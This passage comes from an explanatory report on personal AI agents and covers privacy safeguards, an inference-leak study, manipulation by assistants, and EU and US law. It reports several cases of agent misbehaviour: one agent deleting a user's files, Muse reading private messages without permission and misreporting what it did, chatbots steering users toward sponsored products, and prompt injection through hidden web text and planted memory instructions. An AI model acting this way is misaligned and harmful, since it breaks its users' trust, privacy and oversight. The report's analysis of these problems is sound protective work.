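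For now, the most capable models are too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. Many people who run an agent at home therefore connect it to a model in the cloud, and the agent sends the model's provider whatever notes it needs for each question. Local storage also does not keep out someone who has the device and its passcode, such as a jealous partner, and it does not make the agent reliable. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, said that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

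Confidential computing is meant to give a cloud service some of the privacy of a local one by using hardware that keeps a computer's operator from reading data while a program is using them. A typical session works as follows.

1. A chip in the provider's data centre sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the exact software running there.
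3. The user's device checks the signature and confirms that the software matches a version that outsiders can inspect.
4. The device then sends the data in a form that only the protected area can decrypt.

Apple introduced a cloud system with similar aims, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in 2025. Meta controls the machines that run the ordinary version of Muse. In September 2026 it said it was working on a confidential version and hoped to release it by the end of the year. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) reports that the confidential version would encrypt the user's data with a key that only the user holds.

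The hardware is vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several leading confidential-computing systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Chip makers generally don't promise that their hardware will resist such attacks. This weakness matters because the provider, whom the hardware is supposed to keep out, usually has physical access to it.

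Confidential computing also prevents some useful inspection. Anthropic discovered government surveillance operations on its service because it could read what users typed. A provider that can't read anything would have to find such misuse in other ways, perhaps with automatic checks inside the protected area. The hardware also doesn't restrict what an agent is allowed to send out, so the woman's agent could keep her diagnosis from its provider and then email it to her employer.

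### Permissions and confirmations

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do by mistake or by following an attacker's instructions. Muse users can limit the agent's access to one task, purchase or period of time. A separate system called Sentinel controls Muse's connections. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks everything leaving the user's virtual computer against what the user has authorised. Keeping this decision outside the agent makes sense because a hostile email that compromises Muse does not automatically compromise Sentinel.

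Even a narrow permission can allow a harmful act, such as Muse giving Matt Robb's address to a buyer. Rules about where data may go are also much easier to write than rules about what a sentence will reveal to its reader.

Permissions tend to remain in place after the task that required them is finished, so time limits are also useful here. In *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, the digital-rights group EFF recommends that people regularly list the add-ons and connected services in their software and revoke any they are no longer comfortable with. The drawback is that the agent will need permission again the next time.

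For consequential steps, such as sending an email or paying for a flight, an agent can ask the user to confirm. This works only if people read the requests. According to the technology site Techlicious, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue". The figure alone doesn't show that people were careless, because a careful user would also approve 93% if only the other 7% were bad. A better test would insert some harmful requests and count how many people approved them.

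Meta's executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action could lead them to approve by reflex, which is why Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones. When an action can be undone, an undo button may protect people better than a request for approval. An email can't be taken back once someone has read it, so the system should show the full text and the recipient and ask for confirmation before sending it.

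### Activity logs

A log of what an agent read, sent and changed can help the user discover a leak and stop it from happening again, though it can't prevent the original leak. The program around the model should write the log, because the model's own account may be wrong. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reports that Muse also gave the writer a false account of what it was doing.

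Jenkins and colleagues warn that logs can themselves become a form of surveillance. They suggest layered logs, which might keep routine entries briefly and open detailed ones only to people with a specific reason to see them. Cryptographic checks could show whether anyone had altered an entry. Jenkins and colleagues also point out that someone overseeing an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A log provides only some of the information. If the woman's employer supplied the agent, the employer may also control the log, and the record meant to protect her could then reveal her diabetes to the people she was keeping it from.

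### The work trip

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation very much like hers. They gave five models the memories of invented users, including records that pointed to a sensitive fact such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. Each model then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. In one example, the reply to a travel coordinator never mentions diabetes, but it asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

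Another model read only the replies and tried to guess the sensitive fact. Huang and colleagues had each tested model write five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them gave the fact away. They adjusted the rate of correct guesses by subtracting the rate for the same users without the sensitive records. They then repeated the test, instructing the models to include only the personal details that the recipient needed.

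| Model | Named the fact, no instruction | Named it, with instruction | First guess correct, no instruction | First guess correct, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 53.7% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 59.7% | 33.4% |

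The instruction is well worth including. It nearly eliminated open disclosure for most of the models, and the share of replies that met all the user's stated needs fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. But the instruction was much less effective against hints, and giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason didn't solve the problem.

The form of the memory also mattered. Huang and colleagues removed the names of the conditions from the records but left details such as insulin and glucose monitors. With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of correct first guesses hardly changed, at 20.6%. The rate fell to 14.0% when the memory contained only plain statements such as "The person has type 1 diabetes." A short note may therefore be safer than a collection of receipts, even if the note names the illness.

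These rates probably exaggerate the risk from a single email, because a case counted even if only one of five replies was revealing, and the guessing model was instructed to look for secrets. A busy travel coordinator may not wonder why a traveller wants a fridge, but one who has seen the traveller leave meetings to eat may need only one more clue to guess why.

The table shows which safeguard would stop each leak from the woman's trip. Huang and colleagues suggest removing memories that a task does not need and asking the user before sending a revealing reply, but they did not test either measure.

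| Possible leak | Safeguard that could stop it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's staff read her health notes | Processing on her device, or confidential computing | The agent can still send the notes to others |
| The email says she has diabetes | An instruction to share only what the recipient needs | Hints, such as a request for a medical fridge |
| The email asks for the fridge and a special breakfast | A separate health store, or a filter that removes memories the task does not need | She has to arrange the fridge herself |
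| The agent explains that she can't fly on Thursday because of a clinic appointment | Calendar access that shows only when she is free | The coordinator knows she is busy, but not why |
| Hidden text on a hotel's website tells the agent to send her medical emails | No access to her mailbox during the booking | The agent can still reveal what is in its memory |
| A hint gets past the other safeguards | A confirmation that shows the email and what a reader might guess from it | She may approve it without reading |
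| She approves it by mistake | A log that lets her find the message later | The coordinator has already read it |

The Attribution Shield is not in the table because it rewrites what she tells the assistant, and the agent already has information about her illness. The shield might have helped months earlier, when she first asked about insulin.

She can have the fridge and still keep her secret. The agent could ask the hotel whether the room has one, without mentioning medicine, and send the coordinator only the dates and the price. It should also check the invoice, because her employer would see any charge for a "medical fridge".

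## Limits on influence and reliance, and the law

The chatbot that persuaded people to choose sponsored books had no long record of them, so limiting what it could remember would not have stopped it. Reducing influence and reliance means changing how assistants behave in conversation, or what their providers gain from that behaviour. Lawmakers have begun to do both, mostly to protect children.

### Changing how assistants behave

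Making assistants less relationship-seeking is the change with the best evidence behind it. In the four-week British trial, relationship-seeking models made people more attached without seeming more helpful or improving their emotional health. A provider could therefore make its models less relationship-seeking by default with little measured loss to users. Starting with new users would be kinder, because some people grieve when an update changes a companion they already know.

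An assistant could also encourage people to ask somebody else. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger measure by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Their software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. Mood and wider wellbeing did not clearly change. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

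These effects are small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. The result is still interesting because 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not for company. Some said they asked friends or colleagues questions that they would normally have typed into ChatGPT. A cooler tone would do nothing to stop ChatGPT from replacing those conversations, but a suggestion to ask a colleague might. A suggestion is much easier to ignore than a block, though, so its effect would probably be even smaller.

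Lawmakers have preferred to require reminders. SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, requires companies to give users they know to be minors a notice at least every three hours, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The notice reminds them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may not work and could do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People who seek out a chatbot for company usually know that it is a program, so a reminder tells them nothing new. It may also distress those who are talking to the chatbot because they are isolated. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends instead that systems inviting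 intimate disclosure make clear that the chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care. Neither position is based on a trial of reminders, and Laestadius calls finding the best way to deliver them "a critical research priority".

The three-hour interval is a weakness regardless of the notice's wording. A teenager who opens an app ten times a day for 20 minutes at a time uses it for more than three hours, but might never see the reminder.

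In the e-book experiment, labels on sponsored content did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a promoted book. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books were sponsored, people who had seen the labels throughout were about as likely to change their minds as people who had not, apparently because many of those who saw the labels had not taken them in.

A rule against arguing for sponsored products would probably achieve more, because the chatbot's arguments swayed people far more than the order of its list did. Labels may still be worth having for honesty's sake. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of 48 people in which users said they would accept advertisements in AI answers only with clear disclosure.

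Users can also do something to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that asking for a table, in about thirty tokens, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table presumably helps by putting the price and features of each option side by side, which leaves less room for a sales pitch. But users have to think of asking, and most of the book buyers noticed nothing wrong.

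A deeper remedy is for providers to change what they train their models to achieve. Training on people's immediate approval rewards answers that sound good, whether or not they turn out well. *RLHS* (2025) instead bases the feedback on a simulation of the advice's consequences. In one example, a shopper choosing among three televisions wanted the cheapest one that could play 3D films. A small model trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that all three could, and the shopper picked the cheapest, although the product information did not specify whether that set could. The model trained on simulated outcomes pointed this out and recommended the cheapest set that definitely could.

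*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. People may thank an assistant for bad advice out of politeness, but they are less likely to keep a bad product for that reason. The paper also recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

Both methods depend on someone discovering the mistakes. A buyer soon discovers that a television won't play 3D films, but someone an assistant has convinced of something false may never find out. Learning from real outcomes also requires the provider to keep observing people after the conversation, which adds to the record that other safeguards try to shorten.

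### Support that lonely people value

Limits on chatbots' warmth can look paternalistic, because adults who enjoy an affectionate chatbot have not asked for protection from it. Removing the affection could also hurt the people with the fewest alternatives. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness in the moment about as well as talking to a person. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study in which users of AI companions reported higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among very lonely people.

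The deactivation experiment does not resolve this objection. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who relied on it for company had a good reason not to join. About a fifth of the participants had never used AI socially.

However, the evidence for the benefits is also limited. The Japanese finding is a correlation, and other studies have linked intensive companion use to lower wellbeing. Users can feel relief for an evening without improving over a month, and the British trial found no improvement over that longer period.

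Defaults are easier to defend than bans because they leave adults a choice. If an assistant is reserved by default and an adult makes it warmer, she has at least chosen that. This will not protect someone whose dependence leads her to change the setting, but any rule that leaves adults free to decide has that drawback. The case for firmer limits is stronger for children, who are less able to judge how a month of flattery might affect them.

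### Changing what providers gain

Portable memory would help users leave a provider when they stay only because switching is difficult. A user would ask for a copy of the memories stored about her and load it into a rival service, or have the first company send it directly. Earlier software needed a common format for such transfers, but a language model can interpret notes written in almost any style.

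The exported file may be the most revealing document its owner has. A jealous partner could request it with a few minutes on the owner's unlocked laptop, and a criminal could offer a fake assistant that imports it. The file may also describe friends who never agreed to use either service. After the owner switches services, both companies hold the record unless she deletes the original.

Importing memories into a new assistant also creates a security risk. Loomba and Leong warn that attackers have a reason to tamper with stored memories because these affect what a system does later. An imported file could therefore contain a planted instruction. Services could reduce these risks by requiring the user to sign in again, alerting her before releasing the file and letting her leave out subjects such as health. The receiving service should treat the file as information about her, never as commands.

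Keeping an assistant's memory separate from advertising removes one reason to collect so much information about users. Meta does this for Muse but not for Meta AI, so the separation is a policy that Meta could reverse. Even a legally binding separation wouldn't prevent influence from commissions, because an assistant that earns a fee on boxing gloves can recommend them without an advertising profile.

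A legal duty of loyalty would cover commissions too. Lawyers and trustees already have such a duty and must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar obligations for companies that hold people's data, as "information fiduciaries". Under a strict version, the provider of Layla's assistant could not let its commission affect which gloves came first. The duty would also apply to new tricks, so lawmakers would not have to foresee every one.

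Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies also owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the practices that harm users. A clear statute could settle which duty comes first, but a breach would still be hard to prove, because Layla cannot see why the assistant ranked the gloves as it did. An auditor with access to the system could run the same requests without the commissions and compare the rankings.

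### The argument over data minimisation

Frischmann and Schneier (2026), in *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, propose that governments allow AI companies to collect and use only the data strictly necessary for a task that the user has specified and authorised. Exceptions would require proof of the user's informed consent, and a few clicks on a notice would not be enough.

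Frischmann and Schneier argue for these limits partly because agents work unsupervised, persist across many parts of a person's life and pass tasks to other agents, so users can't easily track where their data goes. Deleting data also ensures that a company can't lose it later. Tying data to tasks restricts what an agent does, because an agent without access to the mailbox can't search it for things to do. They point out that law firms, hospitals and banks already insist on such limits when they buy AI agents, while consumers are encouraged to hand over everything. They don't expect the market to give consumers the same limits, since companies profit from the data.

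Europe and California already have milder rules. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a company's stated purposes, and California's privacy law requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. But a company can state a purpose as broad as "providing a personalised assistant", and almost any data might be necessary for that. Frischmann and Schneier's rule would prevent this by judging necessity against the user's task instead.

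The strongest reply is that the most valuable help often concerns things the user did not think to ask about. Ding and colleagues, whose example was a missed dose of medicine, argue that supporting a person well requires a long-term record and a model of how her life is going. The man whose four separate questions pointed to diabetes never asked the assistant to look for signs of it, so a strict rule could prevent the assistant from connecting the questions and suggesting a blood test.

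The two sides are closer than they seem, because Ding and colleagues do not want a complete digital copy of anyone. They would keep only what an agreed kind of support needs, in a form the person can correct. The two sides actually disagree about how broad a task may be. "Watch for price drops on things I buy" is narrow enough to authorise in advance and requires receipts but not the rest of the mailbox, whereas "Look after my health" could justify collecting nearly everything.

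Agents can be useful under tight limits, as the comparison with hospitals and banks shows, but those customers employ people to write the limits. An ordinary user who had to authorise every task might soon approve them all without reading them. A workable law would probably need ready-made tasks with fixed data limits, plus separate, more demanding consent for broad tasks, such as those involving health. Under such a law, some users would miss a useful warning they never knew to request. That is a real loss, but the alternative is to collect everyone's records in case they reveal a pattern.

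### European law

The GDPR gives people several rights over an assistant's memory. Under Article 15, a person can get a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, including what it has inferred. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when she withdraws the consent the company relied on. Article 20 lets her get the data she provided in a machine-readable form and move it to another service. Loomba and Leong add that the law requires personal data to be accurate and lets people correct mistakes, which would cover the false note about the gluten allergy.

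The right of access covers more data than the right to portability. European regulators interpret Article 20, the portability right, as covering data that a user typed or a service observed, but not what the service inferred from it. A user could therefore see a note that she responds well to nudges after 10 PM, but she would have no right to a portable copy. This may matter little for lock-in, because a rival could draw its own inferences from the same chats.

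These rights address surveillance by companies and part of the difficulty of leaving, but people can use them only if they know that a record exists. A dinner guest could in principle ask what a host's agent had recorded about her illness, but she would first have to suspect that it had recorded something. Companies generally have a month to answer a request, which is too long for someone who needs a conversation deleted before her husband uses the laptop. The GDPR does not limit how affectionate or persuasive an assistant may be, and it does not govern national security agencies.

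The EU's AI Act deals with influence directly. Article 5, whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
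4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm requirement excludes many cases. A chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored novels might meet the first three conditions, but buying an unwanted novel is not a significant harm. The ban could apply if the chatbot used the same method to steer people into ruinous loans. The Act's recitals include harms that build up over time, so an AI companion that gradually isolated its users might also be covered. This would be hard to prove, because an investigator would have to separate the companion's effect from that of the loneliness that led people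 to it. Open, friendly behaviour that makes people dependent without deceiving them probably falls outside both bans unless it exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities.

### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see, correct and delete their personal information and stop companies from selling it. As Loomba and Leong point out, the act expressly counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information. If an AI system inferred from a Californian's questions that he has diabetes, he could therefore ask to see that inference, and have it corrected if he had been asking for his father.

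The right to deletion is narrower because it covers information that a business collected from the person, which arguably leaves out conclusions the business drew itself. The right to stop sales also does little to keep a company from using people's chats to choose advertisements on its own services.

A related law, the Delete Act, helps with data that has already spread. Since August 2026, registered data brokers have had to act on deletion requests that Californians submit through a single state website. This could reduce the data that government agencies buy without a warrant, but only data about people who make a request. Like the GDPR, California's privacy laws mainly cover records, so they offer little protection against emotional or cognitive dependency.

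### Companion-chatbot laws

The laws on companion chatbots come closest to dealing with attachment. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws twelve US states had passed by September. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to sources of help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

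California and New York have since passed much stricter laws for minors. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the enacted California text, and the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) gives the bill text.

| | California (Adam's Law) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who gets the protections | Children, or all users if the company does not check ages | Everyone the company has not established to be an adult |
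| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules from age 16 | No use of health or personal matters from earlier sessions, or from more than 12 hours before |
| Time limits | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Banned |
| Attachment | Reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance or simulating romance | No claims to feel emotions or to have a personal relationship with the user |
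| Advertising | No targeting based on a child's personal information in chats | No specific rule |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | The attorney general |

Both laws can apply to general assistants as well as products sold as companions. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, including whether it can sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's definition is broader and covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service.

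The rules on memory are unusually direct. Ireri describes a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT's memory stored intimate details and helped keep him engaged. Her account cites no court finding that supports this, and experimental trials so far have not shown that memory itself creates much attachment. Legislators acted as a precaution, which is easier to justify for children than for adults.

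New York's version could stop assistants from giving useful help. If a 15-year-old with coeliac disease asks for dinner ideas, an assistant is not allowed to use a note from last week about her illness. California exempts user preferences and information needed for a child's safety, so the same assistant could remember her illness there. The Business Council, a business group, objected to a version of New York's bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools. That seems exaggerated, since an assistant can help with algebra without flattering students or claiming to be their friend. But some companies may find it simpler to exclude minors than to redesign their products.

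Neither law's memory rule requires companies to delete stored conversations. California's restricts the use of old conversations in new ones, so a company can switch memory off and still keep the chats. A June 2026 draft would have made deletion within 48 hours the default, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law prohibits selling children's information and limits what else companies may do with it.

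Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap, because it removes SB 243's three-hour reminders when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own reminders and time limits do not begin until July.

These laws protect adults much less. Once a company has established that a user is an adult, it must still follow the rules on crisis referrals and on disclosing that a chatbot is not human. But neither state's companion laws stop its chatbot from remembering everything the user says, flattering them or encouraging them to rely on it. The laws also do little about practical dependency or the loss of skills at any age.

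General consumer law may fill part of that gap. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Laws against deceptive business practices protect customers of any age, whether or not a chatbot counts as a companion, but they are a poor fit for an assistant that is hard to give up because it is pleasant, and that deceives no one.
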